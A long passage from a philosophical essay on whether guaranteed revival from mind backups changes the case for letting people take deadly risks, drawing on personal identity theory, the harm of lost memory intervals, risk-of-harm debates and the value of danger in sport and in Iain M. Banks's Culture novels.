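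Branching identity offers the parachutist more than Parfit does, because before the recording she can expect that she herself will wake up in the clinic. But Cerullo has to explain how A and B can both be her without being each other. Some philosophers think that a person is made up of stages spread out in time. On their view, there were two people all along, who shared their early stages and separated later, like two railway lines that share the same track for part of the way. This is consistent, but it means that two people went into the scanner on the morning of the jump. Someone who finds that hard to believe can get most of the same comfort from Parfit's view.

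### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Chalmers uses transitivity against the objectors to argue for survival. Suppose doctors replace one per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. It seems obvious that Dave is still there. They replace another one per cent every month until, after a hundred months, nothing biological is left. If Dave is the same person after each replacement as before it, then by transitivity he is the same person at the end as at the beginning. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing a small part of a brain, perhaps a single neuron, can kill a person.

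One could say instead that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so we might all be dying the same way without knowing it.

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to say why he wouldn't survive an instantaneous replacement, which amounts to destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

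Goldwater denies that gradual replacement is a form of uploading. Replacing a sheet of paper fibre by fibre may preserve the sheet, but it is not the same as faxing it. This distinction matters for revival. If the parachutist had gradual replacement done before the jump, it might let her survive in a tougher brain, and she might not need a backup. But it can't help once a fall has destroyed her brain and only a record remains. So even if Chalmers is right about gradual replacement, extending his conclusion to restoration depends on the claim that speed makes no difference.

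Chalmers leans towards thinking that destructive uploading preserves the person, but he isn't sure and says he would hesitate to undergo it. He is much more confident that gradual uploading would preserve the person.

### Patients whose brains stopped

Hayworth's essay begins with a fictional man who has an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, deep in his brain. It is about to burst, and to reach it, surgeons would have to cool him to 10 °C and stop his heart for an hour. His doctor admits that all communication between his neurons would stop too. The man decides that nobody could come back from that, refuses the operation and dies a week later. Surgeons have performed this operation on a limited basis since the late 1950s, and Hayworth says that hundreds of reports describe patients who went on to live high-functioning lives.

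These patients wake up as themselves, as far as anyone can tell. If they really are the same people, a person can't be an unbroken stream of brain activity, and the parachutist need not fear an interruption in itself. Hayworth goes further. He thinks the patients survive because the wiring of their brains stores their memories and habits, and that they would also survive if that wiring were copied well enough. In the procedure he imagines, technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, fill it with plastic resin, slice it up and scan it in steps of five nanometres. They then simulate the scanned brain in a computer attached to a robot body.

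The surgery can't support that second step. The surgical patient keeps both his wiring and the tissue it is made of, whereas Hayworth's procedure keeps only a description of the wiring. Olson and Hayworth would both expect the patient to survive, Olson because the same organism wakes up and Hayworth because the memories are the same, so the operation gives no reason to prefer either theory.

It does give both of them a reason to accept rescue. If the parachutist's heart stops on landing and the protector repairs her brain and restarts it, she is in much the same position as the aneurysm patients. Cryonics is a more extreme case. Chalmers finds it natural to think of reactivating a frozen brain as waking someone from a long coma, but he leaves open whether a copy made from a scan of that brain would be the same person. He also imagines technicians running a series of copies made from better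 and better scans before reactivating the brain itself. A pessimist about uploading would say that the original person came back only when the brain was reactivated.

Rescue has difficult cases too. If the landing destroyed half the parachutist's brain and the protector rebuilt that half from her backup, the result would be part rescue and part restoration. Olson requires at least some of her matter to carry over, but the protector still wouldn't know how much is enough.

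In Roger Williams's novel, the objection hardly applies to Caroline's deaths under contract, which end in something like rescue. But if Olson is right, the rabies killed her, and the woman who has competed since only remembers being her.

### Backups made years before the death

Olson thinks the age of a backup makes no difference, because even a scan made as someone dies would not preserve her. He imagines a scan of Wittgenstein's brain made shortly before the philosopher's death in 1951. Decades later, the British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica, to spare the man himself a traumatic interrogation, while the Austrian Wittgenstein Society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract visitors. Both have the same scan and would have to do exactly the same things with it, so Olson sees no way for one to get the man and the other a copy.

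Chalmers thinks people will probably judge a delayed copy as they judge other uploads. He notes that the main differences are the delay and perhaps that the original goes on living in the meantime. I think the second difference matters more than he allows. A copy scanned at the moment of death can carry on from the end of the person's life. If a woman is restored from an old backup, the copy continues her life from the day of the scan, and no one carries on from the years she lived after it.

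Eric Schwitzgebel's robot Shriya, for example, dies at thirty-five with a backup from when she was twenty-five. Suppose the clinic repeats its mistake and restores the backup while she is still alive. The older Shriya meets a young woman who shares her childhood but has never heard of her closest friends or the work she has done since. The older Shriya might feel protective towards her, as if towards a younger sister. But she would be even less willing than the parachutist to accept the other woman's existence as a reason to die.

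This is a problem for replies that rely on psychological continuity. Parfit and Cerullo can reassure Shriya at twenty-five, who has two futures when she lies down in the scanner. One lasts ten years and ends in an accident, and the other begins after it. They can offer less reassurance to Shriya at thirty-five as she falls, because her only link to the woman in the clinic is the younger self they both remember.

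The parachutist's backup has the same structure, since she also lived on after the scan, but only for a few hours. Someone who agrees with Parfit could treat losing those hours like forgetting an afternoon. How much worse it is to lose ten years depends on whether death can be a matter of degree. If it can, an old backup is a harder case than a scan made at death for everyone who thinks copies can preserve people.

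### What a protector could still offer

If the objection is right, the hard paternalist's reason for grounding the plane applies again. The chance that rescue fails then matters, however many backups the protector keeps. Suppose that rescue succeeds after nine deaths in ten (another invented figure). A jump that kills one person in a thousand would then permanently destroy one in ten thousand, even with perfect backups. The protector would have to consider what each danger does to the brain, and could be less strict about drowning in cold water than about explosives.

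Backups would still be useful. Usul imagines a man who records his mind before rafting on lava, and compares the recording to life insurance, which is "not for one's own benefit". As the man burns, his only comfort is that the copy will look after the people he loves. Goldwater also grants that a copy could be worth having, since the parachutist's copy could bring up her daughter and finish any work she left undone.

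This would also make her jump more purely self-regarding. One of the better reasons to stop a parent from taking a deadly risk is that her child depends on her, and a backup removes much of that concern. It therefore strengthens the case of people who would have let her jump anyway, but doesn't answer a protector that objects to her death for her own sake. How much the backup comforts her family would depend on whether they believe the copy is her. A husband who agreed with Olson would mourn his wife while living with a copy who loved him but whom he considered a stranger.

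The protector couldn't find out whether people survive restoration by asking those it had restored, because all of them would sincerely say they had survived. Tests of resemblance wouldn't help either. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed testing whether an upload can convince a judge that it is the original person. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that an actor could spend ten years studying Kurzweil, and that the actor's upload might then pass as Kurzweil's.

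The objection also raises a problem with consent. If it is right, a parachutist who jumps because she expects to wake up in the clinic resembles Dworkin's man who steps out of a window expecting to float. Even a soft paternalist could then hold her back long enough to warn her. But the protector would first have to be sure enough of the metaphysics to call her belief a mistake. Mandik calls the willingness to bet one's life on such questions "metaphysical daring", and the parachutist may have more of it than the protector.

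She might also accept the objection and still want to jump. Mill would let her, but a protector that would have stopped her before backups existed has no new reason to allow it now.

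## The view that a death undone still does harm

Even if the objection about copies is mistaken and the woman who wakes up in the clinic is the parachutist, something bad may have happened to her. The case for letting her jump assumed that revival removes the serious and irreversible loss. Someone can doubt this without a theory of personal identity, by comparing what she has when she wakes up with what she had before she fell.

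People usually say death is bad because it deprives the dead person of the good things she would have had if she had lived. Revival returns most of these. A woman of forty who dies on Monday and wakes up on Tuesday can still look forward to her old age. The harm that remains is mostly in the past. She has lost the hours between her backup and her death, and she may have suffered as she died. A protector that would restrict her because of these harms has to show that they are bad enough to outweigh her liberty.

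### Promises, prizes and crimes

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a robot, Shriya, who dies parachuting and is restored from her March backup, losing five months. He hesitates to call this a death because he thinks it differs so much from human and animal death that it deserves another word. He compares it to Mario losing his progress and returning to a save point in the video game. Still, he says that five months "is not trivial", and he asks whether Alaleh, who moved in next door with her, should mourn. A reader of his blog thought she obviously should, since we mourn a broken mug or a wasted afternoon. That is a fair point about mourning, but a loss can be worth mourning without being serious enough to justify stopping someone from parachuting.

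The lost interval also affects what Shriya owes to other people. She keeps her possessions, because Schwitzgebel doesn't think a death like hers entitles anyone to inherit them. But in July she promised to give lectures in China, and the restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should keep it if her backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it is from her childhood. The first answer fits how we treat ordinary forgetting. A lecturer who forgets that she accepted an invitation should still turn up once someone shows her the letter, because her hosts have relied on her word. It is less clear why a longer gap should release Shriya, since her hosts relied on her just as much. The best explanation is probably that after a long enough gap the promise is no longer quite hers.

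Suppose Shriya also committed a crime in July. She might say that a different person did it, and Schwitzgebel offers an argument for this. If someone had installed her March backup in a second body straight away, the woman in that body would not be to blame for what the first Shriya did in July. The actual case differs only in that the installation came later. But this argument from branching proves too much for anyone who accepts that the restored Shriya is the one who died, because the woman in the second body would have had no claim to Shriya's possessions either, yet the restored Shriya gets them back. Schwitzgebel also asks whether she should accept a Nobel prize for work she did after the backup. If she accepts it, it would be hard for her to justify refusing a prison sentence for the crime.

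A reader of the newsletter edition of *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* worried that if restoration wiped out guilt, anyone who didn't mind losing a few months could commit a crime, then die and come back innocent. The reader felt strongly that the law should therefore punish the restored person. This argument is about deterrence, so it holds whether or not she deserves the punishment. It also means that a protector can't always assume a deadly hobby affects only the person who chose it, because she could be using it to escape what she owes to others.

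Schwitzgebel's longer intervals are harder to describe as lost progress. He says a Shriya restored from a childhood backup would probably grow into a very different person. Imperfect backups raise a similar problem. Small errors hardly matter, because people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day. With large enough errors, though, the restored person would only resemble her. Since neither case has an obvious place to draw a line, Schwitzgebel concludes that whether someone has died, and whether she is still the same person, would become matters of degree.

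If he is right, the assumption that the restored person is the one who died can be more or less true. It is safest for someone like the parachutist, who made her backup a few hours before the jump. But the time since the backup is only a rough guide. A woman who spent the five months after her backup doing the same job in the same town has lost less than one who spent them having a baby or leaving her religion.

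Shriya is an AI person, and not everything about her case carries over to human beings. Engineers can copy most AI systems precisely, but the first human backups would probably contain errors, so Schwitzgebel's question about imperfect copies would matter more for humans. Human bodies also age, and it isn't clear whether a woman restored with the mind she had at twenty-five should get a body to match. The puzzles about promises, crimes and mourning do carry over, because they come from the gap in Shriya's memory and would arise for anyone with a backup. Schwitzgebel stipulates that Shriya is conscious and has humanlike emotions, but he notes that real AI persons might not be humanlike at all unless policy required it, so she may be a better guide to backed-up humans than to most AIs.

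### Amnesia or a small death

Schwitzgebel wonders whether losing five months is more like amnesia than death. The social scientist Robin Hanson (2017) offers a way to think about this in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, which describes a future economy of "ems", working emulations of human brains that run on computers. An em can split off a copy to do a short job, after which the copy ends and the em carries on without memory of the work. One em plumber remembers working only two hours a day for twenty years, but every day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job each, and only one went on to the next day.

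Hanson compares such a copy to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party and won't remember the evening. Towards the end she could think that she is about to die, since the person who wakes up tomorrow won't remember what she did. Or she could think, "I will go on tomorrow. I just won't remember what I did." Hanson predicts that ems will take the second attitude because it helps them get along, not because it is philosophically correct. An em who thought of every shift as a death sentence would presumably be miserable. The prediction is about how people might learn to live with lost intervals, so it doesn't settle whether they would be right to feel calm about them.

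The obvious reply is that the partygoer's brain survives the party, while the Shriya who lived from March to August has no future. The party may leave the partygoer with a hangover or a dislike of one of the guests, even if she can't say why. When Shriya dies in August, none of the ways she changed since March survive. If she made a friend in May and changed her mind about politics in June, nobody will wake up with that friendship or those opinions.

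Someone who holds that there is only one Shriya will answer that she does have a future but enters it without her last five months. The two sides disagree about what a person wants when she wants a future, though they can agree on every fact about what happens to her. If she only wants to be there, restoration gives her that. If she also wants her present attachments and projects to continue, the older the backup, the less restoration gives her. Most people probably want both. The comparison with a party would not much comfort a woman of thirty-five who learned that she would wake up tomorrow with the mind she had at twenty-five and wouldn't recognise her husband.

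Calling the loss amnesia wouldn't make it small. Losing ten years of memories to a head injury is terrible, and the patient's doctors would have done a great deal to prevent it. A protector therefore doesn't need to decide between amnesia and a small death before acting, because the age of the backup matters more than the name. Losing a few hours is minor under either description, and losing ten years is grave.

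This suggests that the protector could ask for a fresh backup before every jump rather than impose a ban. Under Dworkin's rule about the least restrictive means, a protector worried about lost months should pay for frequent backups before it forbids anything. This reply works less well for someone who expects to be restored from an old record and cannot make a new one.

### Whether a danger that can be undone is still a risk

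Whether a jumper who is certain to come back is taking a risk depends on what "risk" means. In his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Risk", the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007) says that in everyday use the word refers, often rather vaguely, to situations where something undesirable may or may not happen. He then distinguishes five more specialised meanings.

In the first sense, a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when someone calls lung cancer one of the major risks of smoking. The parachutist doesn't want to hit the ground with a failed parachute, and this may or may not happen. Her death is therefore still a risk. The protector will reverse it, which removes only the risk of permanent death.

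In the second sense, a risk is the cause of such an event, as when someone calls smoking a health risk. The jump remains a risk in this sense as long as it can kill her.

The third meaning is the probability of the unwanted event. A backup doesn't make the parachute more reliable, so the jump is as likely to kill her as before, but less likely to kill her permanently. Two people who disagree about "the risk" of the jump could both be right if one means death and the other means permanent death.

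The fourth is the statistical expectation value, which multiplies the probability by some measure of severity. Sven Ove Hansson traces this usage to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Analysts often measure severity by the number of people killed, in which case each jump still carries an expected 0.001 deaths. If they measured lost time instead, a backup would sharply reduce the expected loss. One chance in a thousand of losing forty years comes to about two weeks per jump, compared with less than four hours for a five-month-old backup and about eleven seconds for a three-hour-old one. The result depends mostly on the choice of measure, and these figures leave out pain.

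In the fifth meaning, people decide "under risk" when they know the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they don't. Revival makes no difference to this. The parachutist in the example knows the odds, so she decides under risk. Hansson points out that people rarely know a probability for certain outside textbook cases with dice or coins, so real jumpers mostly decide under uncertainty.

In most of these senses the jump is still risky. It is also risky in the everyday sense, unless the speaker means only permanent death. Hansson also observes that a risk requires something unknown. In Roger Williams's novel, Caroline enters a contract knowing that she will die and come back. She is hardly taking a risk of death, because her death is certain, but she still goes through the dying. There can therefore be harm without risk, so showing that a reversible death involves no risk of permanent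 loss wouldn't show that it involves no harm.

### Undoing a harm and compensating for it

If a surgeon reattaches a severed finger and it works as well as before, the surgeon has largely undone the injury. If an insurer pays for the finger, the patient may be satisfied, but the finger is still missing. Like the surgery, revival largely undoes the loss of the parachutist's future, but it can't undo the lost interval. When Alaleh tells Shriya what happened over the summer, or someone gives Shriya free knitting lessons, they compensate her for months she still doesn't remember.

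How much is left to compensate depends on what we compare her condition with. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry discusses two tests for harm in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. On the counterfactual test, an event harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it. On the historical test, which Perry prefers, it harms her if she is worse off than she was before it. By the counterfactual test, the accident harms Shriya, since otherwise she would still have her five months and the week she spent waiting for a new body. The historical test gives the same result if "before" means just before she jumped. If it meant the moment of her backup, she would have lost almost nothing, even if the backup were ten years old. That can't be right, so a defender of the historical test should use the moment before the jump.

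*Harm and risks of harm*, a thesis, also adopts the historical test and measures harm by well-being. On that view, forgetting might sometimes leave a person better off. Schwitzgebel imagines that the restored Shriya falls into unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping to come back from a record made before the depression began, and he asks whether this is suicide. A protector would have good reason to doubt that such a decision was voluntary in the way the parachutist's is. It could also help her better by treating the depression, which would not take away everything else she had done in those months. Her earlier self might also run into the same troubles again, with no memory of them.

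Full compensation doesn't make up for everything done to a victim. In *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Adriana Placani borrows an example from Joel Feinberg in which a man breaks his promise to a woman and, by luck, leaves her better off. Feinberg thought the broken promise still set back her interest in being able to settle part of her own future. Similarly, a murder victim who was revived and made rich might be better off than before, but her killer would still have wronged her.

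### A deleted backup that nobody needed

Schwitzgebel also imagines that a Dr. Evil deletes Shriya's backup. Nobody notices, and she never has an accident that would require it. He says Dr. Evil has surely wronged her by putting her at risk, but he doesn't know how much, or whether the wrong is closer to assault or to reckless endangerment. The case is a good test for a dispute among legal philosophers over whether exposing someone to a risk can harm her even if the bad outcome never happens.

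Claire Finkelstein thinks that exposing someone to a risk can harm them even if the feared outcome never happens. In her example, a pilot flies with an engine he should have repaired, and the plane lands safely. The passengers preferred not to be in a group of people with a raised chance of dying, and he frustrated that preference. Finkelstein thinks this made them worse off during the flight, and that the safe landing doesn't cancel the harm. By the same reasoning, Dr. Evil harms Shriya as soon as he deletes her backup, because he frustrates her preference for having one.

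Critics reply that a passenger belongs to many groups. To use invented figures, she might have a 50 per cent chance of dying as a passenger on a plane with that defect, but only a 5 per cent chance as someone who flies on a Thursday. Whether the pilot frustrated her preference therefore seems to depend on how we describe her. This objection has less force in Shriya's case, because whether her backup exists doesn't depend on which group we put her in.

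Stephen Perry thinks that putting someone at risk may wrong them but is never in itself a harm. *Lex Loci 2013* (2013) summarises his argument that, if the universe is deterministic, someone with full information would know in advance which exposures lead to injury. Risk would then reflect only our ignorance, so being at risk would not be a separate harm. On this view, if Shriya was never going to need her backup, losing it did not set back her health or safety. Perry could still say that Dr. Evil wronged her and destroyed something expensive that she had paid for. Finkelstein replies that Perry has assumed that bad outcomes are the only harms worth compensating.

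Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives a similar example of a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never knows she was there. Rowe lists Finkelstein, Placani and the philosopher John Oberdiek among those who think such a risk can itself be a harm. Oberdiek thinks risks do harm by taking away safe options. If a bullet passes just beside your head, one step to the left would have killed you, so you were less free to move than you thought. Placani finds this odd as an account of attempted murder, since the victim's complaint is surely that someone tried to kill her, not that she couldn't safely step left. The account also fails for a victim in a coma, who couldn't have moved anyway. Placani argues that intentional attacks harm people by denying them the respect they are owed, even if the bullet misses and they never find out.

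Oberdiek's account seems to fit the deleted backup much better than it fits the bullet. Before the deletion, Shriya could go parachuting and lose a few months at worst. Afterwards, every jump might kill her for good, and she keeps making choices she would probably have made differently if she had known. Placani's account also applies if Dr. Evil deletes the record so that her next accident will be final. It applies less clearly if a careless technician wipes the record by mistake, since Placani allows that negligence can offend against dignity but doesn't try to say when.

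Most of the debate has gone against Finkelstein. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risk is either not harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. Yan Kai Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of Finkelstein's desire-based view but concedes that it is widely unpopular. The law could protect backups without settling the question. Adar and Ronen Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, propose remedies for carelessness that injures nobody, arguing that if the law aims to prevent unacceptable risks, it need not require harm. Shriya might then have a claim against a company that lost her record, even if she never needed it.

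None of this gives the protector a reason to stop the parachutist. She wants to make the jump with the risk it involves, so under Finkelstein's theory her exposure to it isn't a harm. Placani sets aside risks that people consent to, because free and informed consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. Perry would say she suffers no harm unless the jump goes wrong.

### Pain, grief and waiting

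If the parachute fails, the parachutist may be terrified for a minute or more before she hits the ground. Restoration would spare her the memory, but she would still have been terrified. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalls what someone told him about the drug his wife received during childbirth: "It doesn't make it hurt less, it just keeps you from remembering afterward." He found it strange that the prospect of pain couldn't scare him once he had seen that he wouldn't remember it.

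His reaction seems to be about fear more than about how bad the pain is. A surgeon who operated without anaesthetic and then gave a drug to erase the memory would still have hurt the patient badly. So even a perfect restoration leaves some harm, and a protector has to count it. But the parachutist has accepted a small chance of a bad minute. Someone who spends two days dying under a rockfall suffers far more than she probably agreed to risk, which gives the protector a strong reason to reach her quickly, or at least to make sure she can call for help.

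The death harms other people too. Anyone who depends on Shriya has to manage without her for the week she is gone. Those who trust the guarantee might wait as families do during a long operation, while those who don't may grieve as if she were dead. Revival doesn't always end the loss. If a mother dies in August and her last backup is from the previous summer, she may come home to a baby she doesn't remember having. If she met and married a man that spring, he would remember their wedding and she wouldn't know who he was.

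Mill counted only direct effects on others, so he would probably not have thought the husband's sorrow made her jump an injury to him. But he thought that people who take on responsibilities to others can owe them more care than they owe themselves. On that basis, a protector could fairly remind her to update her backup before she jumps, and perhaps insist on it while she has a baby at home.

### Killing without consent

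Now suppose that someone pushes a passenger out of the plane without a parachute, and the protector restores him from a backup made that morning. He loses the same few hours and feels the same kind of terror as the parachutist would have, but she agreed to the danger and he didn't. Her liberty was the reason for letting her risk these harms, but the attacker has no liberty to push someone else out of a plane. The protector therefore has nothing to weigh against the passenger's claim to be left alone, so even a small harm to him is a reason to prevent the attack.

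Placani's argument supports this. If a shot that misses can wrong someone who never hears it, a push that leaves him dead for an afternoon surely wrongs him too. The attacker has treated the victim's life as something to use up, and the protector's ability to repair the damage doesn't change that. A protector that let murders happen and revived the victims afterwards would leave everyone exposed to anyone who wanted to kill them.

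Restoration would also make some violence harder to discover. A man could kill his wife every few weeks, and each time she would come back from a record made before the attack. She wouldn't remember the attack, so she couldn't testify against him or decide to leave him over it. A protector that waited for victims to complain would never hear from her. This gives the protector an extra reason to stop violence before it happens.

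Schwitzgebel asks whether killing Shriya would be murder, and whether it would matter if her backup were ten days or ten years old. The older the backup, the more the killer has taken from her, so a court might reasonably give a longer sentence. But even a fresh backup wouldn't make the killing permissible. In another example, firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, who have backups from seven months ago, and Schwitzgebel thinks they should probably save the humans. The backups are a reason to save the humans first when there isn't time for everyone, but they wouldn't justify leaving Shriya to burn if the firefighters had time to save her too.

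He worries that if irreplaceable people always came first, being impossible to restore would become a kind of privilege. A human might refuse a backup to keep her priority. A protector that could save everyone would avoid this problem, and it would have no excuse for treating backups as a substitute for protection. It could let the parachutist risk a jump over an empty field, but it should stop her from coming down over a crowded playground, even if every child there had been backed up that morning.

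## The view that danger without lasting loss is not what risk-takers want

A protector could accept every argument for letting the parachutist jump and still disappoint her, because she wanted a dangerous jump. With a fresh backup, a fatal accident would probably mean only a bad minute and a few lost hours, so she may feel that the protector has allowed a different activity from the one she wanted.

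Iain M. Banks wrote about people in her position in *Look to Windward* (2000), one of his novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful spacefaring civilisation that relies on extremely powerful AIs called Minds. Much of the novel takes place on Masaq', a ring-shaped artificial world where a Mind looks after billions of inhabitants. Masaq' is famous for extreme sports that occasionally kill people, including rafting along a river of lava. The Mind could instantly move the rafters to safety. If it didn't, anyone who died with a backup would wake up in a new body. Some inhabitants refuse backups, and others call these people "disposables".

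Ziller, a composer in exile from an alien society, tours the sights with Kabe, another alien resident, and they keep returning to what the rafters are doing. The reviewer in Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* began to wish that Banks would get to the point. Ziller and Kabe ask whether it is cheating to court danger when you know that someone will reactivate you, and whether it is wasteful and childish to go without a backup and risk a death that serves no purpose. A rafter who accepted both criticisms would have to stay at home or try a simulation, and Ziller and Kabe also wonder whether a simulation would be any different.

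### Cheating and waste

People usually cheat by breaking a rule to get ahead of someone else. A lava rafter need not be racing anybody, and a backup gives her no advantage on the river. She might cheat her friends if she told them the story and left out the backup, since they would admire her for risking more than she did, but she can avoid this by mentioning it.

*Bricoleurs in SF*, an article about characters who live outside science-fiction utopias, makes the related complaint that leaving a utopia for somewhere dangerous, with a backup safely at home, could be simply an act of privilege, like a gap year. The locals face the same dangers without a backup. The complaint would be fair against a visitor who claimed to live as the locals do, but it hardly applies to the parachutist if everyone else on the plane has a backup too.

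The rafter may still be cheating herself. Perhaps she went to the river to find out how she behaves when her life is at stake, which she can't do with a backup. A disposable can say this without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and it is the version of the charge that should worry the protector.

The charge of waste is easier to quantify. Banks writes in *A few notes on The Culture* that people in the Culture normally live for about 350 to 400 years, so a disposable who burns to death at fifty gives up at least three centuries for an afternoon on the lava. He also writes that the Culture sees death as "giving shape to life" and thinks it bad manners to pretend that death isn't natural. But death at four hundred can also give a life shape, after a person has had time to finish what she started. So although the disposables might seem to live by this philosophy, it doesn't follow that an accident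 at fifty would give their lives a better shape.

Whether the disposable is wasting her life depends on what she gains from the extra risk. If the afternoon would have been just as good with a backup, she has risked three centuries of life for no benefit.

### What danger adds to a climb

J. S. Russell, a philosopher of sport, gives the disposables a reason. He defines a dangerous sport as one whose own activities create a significant risk of losing or seriously impairing some basic human capacity, and distinguishes such sports from amusements like bungee-jumping. A hard climb tests a person's body, will, emotions and ingenuity together, close to the limit of what she can do. Russell thinks people discover and affirm who they are by trying to push that limit back, which he calls self-affirmation. In a 2005 passage that Big Think quotes, he says dangerous sport makes us face physical threats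 to "those things that we cannot put a value on."

A backup almost makes it possible to put a value on the climber's life, because if a fall kills her, she loses the morning and the expense of rebuilding her is high but finite. But Russell's definition sets no minimum duration for the loss. A climber who breaks her neck and can't move until the protector mends her that evening has lost a basic capacity for most of a day. It is debatable whether that loss is serious enough to make her sport dangerous.

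The sociologist Stephen Lyng, who flew planes for skydivers while studying them, described something similar in 1990, which he called "edgework". Edgeworkers take on a clear threat to their bodies, their minds or their sense of an ordered life, and they value the skill of keeping control when close to chaos. A parachutist, a typical edgeworker, has only seconds to sort out a tangled canopy, even if her mind is backed up. Lyng thought the edge could also lie between consciousness and unconsciousness, or between sanity and madness, rather than between life and death, and guaranteed revival would not remove those edges.

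In *A Plea for Risk* (2013), the philosophers Philip Ebert and Simon Robertson argue that the risks of mountaineering can be part of what makes it worth doing, and not just something its benefits outweigh. On that view, a protector that removes the risk of permanent death may also remove some of mountaineering's value.

The philosopher Leslie Howe is more doubtful. Howe (2008), in *Remote Sport*, points out that anyone who simply wanted risk could drive blindfolded at high speed. Climbers want to reach the summit and go home relatively unharmed. They pick a risky route because it is harder, which makes success more satisfying. Climbers take great care over their ropes and paddlers wear helmets, which would make no sense if danger were the goal. Howe quotes Kevin Krein, who thinks adventure athletes want their survival to depend on their own judgement and skill, and don't seek situations in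 which they will probably die.

A backup is a good way to distinguish these views because it makes death reversible without changing the mountain. If Howe is right that risk is secondary, a climber should accept a backup about as readily as a helmet, but she may have a reason to decline it if Ebert and Robertson are right.

However, Howe's account also gives a reason to hesitate. Risky climbs are hard partly because they demand more skill and endurance, which a backup wouldn't change, and partly because people are afraid. Someone who can easily walk along a kerb may freeze on a ledge of the same width above a long drop. Howe thinks that whatever is valuable about acting despite fear is lost if the fear disappears entirely. Reinhold Messner, one of the most accomplished mountaineers alive, called himself a timid person and said that he kept putting himself in frightening situations to overcome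 them. He might lose something by having a backup even if he had no wish to die.

How much he would lose depends on whether a backup makes people less afraid. The parachutist would probably be terrified under a failed parachute whatever she believed about her revival, since people scream on roller coasters they know are safe. Howe also reports Ruth Seifert's view that mountaineers accept risk only in the abstract, and assume that terrible things happen to other people because they themselves are careful. If she is right, many climbers already climb as if they couldn't be killed, and a backup would change their experience less than Russell's account suggests.

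The climber Willi Unsoeld said of such adventures, "It has to be real enough to kill you." He presumably meant permanent death. A jump with a backup can still kill the jumper, so it meets his test only if his words are taken literally.

### Rescue that is always near

A protector that can reach anybody in seconds may spoil a climb more than a backup does. Howe explains that the remoteness climbers seek depends more on distance from help than on distance in kilometres. A broken leg on a football pitch is painful and inconvenient, but on a mountainside it can mean a slow and lonely death. Some sports are more likely than climbing to injure people, and Howe calls Formula One racing extremely dangerous, but the driver has doctors waiting beside the track.

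Some people in these sports worry that depending even on today's rescue services weakens self-reliance. The writer and climber Jon Krakauer found that the most rewarding part of mountaineering was making critical decisions and dealing with the consequences. Climbers have similar arguments about bolts. A bolt fixed in the rock holds a falling climber more dependably than gear she has placed herself, and one writer whom Howe discusses thinks climbing on bolts is less authentic because it removes most of the doubt about how the climb will end.

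If a protector were watching, no place on Earth would be remote in this sense. A climber who refuses a backup but leaves the protector free to catch her when she slips gives up much less safety than she may think. To deal with the consequences herself, she would also have to ask it not to help, and believe that it won't. (The Death Contract in Roger Williams's novel keeps help away for a few hours but still ends in revival.) The disposables on Masaq' have the same difficulty, because the Mind is watching the river.

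### Courage when death is reversible

Some philosophers think that much more than sport depends on human vulnerability. In *Mortal Immortals* (1989), Martha Nussbaum compared humans with the Greek gods. She argued that a god who cannot die cannot be brave in the way a soldier can, because courage as we know it involves risking death or terrible injury. She also argued that other virtues would change without death, and that people love and strive as intensely as they do partly because their time is limited. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argued more broadly that valuing itself, as we understand it, depends on having a limited life. He reasoned that we have to choose what to do with our time, and that ideas like danger, loss and safety get much of their meaning from our mortality.

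Banks's restless citizens seem to support this view. David Horwich, writing in Strange Horizons, says that the absence of threat or risk can make life in the Culture seem meaningless to some of its people. His example is Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, who is a master of many games but has started to feel that nothing is worth playing for. Another character tells him that the Culture cannot provide him with "sufficient threats". Gurgeh then agrees to a five-year mission to a distant empire, where success in an enormously complicated game determines people's social rank and the winner becomes emperor.

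At home, Gurgeh had nothing at stake in his games except prestige. In the empire, the result of a match matters greatly to the players and the whole society, and it would matter just as much if he had a backup. His boredom is therefore better evidence that people need their actions to have consequences than that they need to be able to die.

Scheffler's argument also has limited relevance to revival, because he is writing about people who live forever, and guaranteed revival only means that an accident won't kill someone permanently. People in the Culture have backups and still usually die at about four hundred. The parachutist would keep ageing after her restoration, unless the protector could prevent that too, and she would still have to choose between spending her forties at sea and spending them with her daughter. Nussbaum's point about courage is harder to answer, because courage concerns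 how people face danger, however long they live.

Nussbaum later changed her mind about her argument, and the philosopher John Martin Fischer has argued that an immortal life could be worth living. People who couldn't die could still suffer pain, fail at what they most wanted to do and lose the people they loved, so they would have plenty of occasions for courage. A rafter who knows how much burning hurts needs some courage to get on the raft, especially if the Mind will rescue her and she will remember the pain.

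Banks gives an extreme case in *Surface Detail*, where Vatueil, a soldier in a virtual war, repeatedly dies in action and wakes up each time for another mission. In *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the novels, Norman judges Vatueil's existence by two conditions that Fischer and Ruth Curl took from the philosopher Bernard Williams. An immortal life is attractive only if the person who goes on living is really the same person, and if the life ahead appeals to him. Norman thinks Vatueil's life meets neither condition. Vatueil digs tunnels, suffers torture and once returns with part of himself missing because of a faulty download. When a doctor asks whether he feels he is being punished, he says, "Borderline". He clearly has something to be brave about, even though he wakes up after each death.

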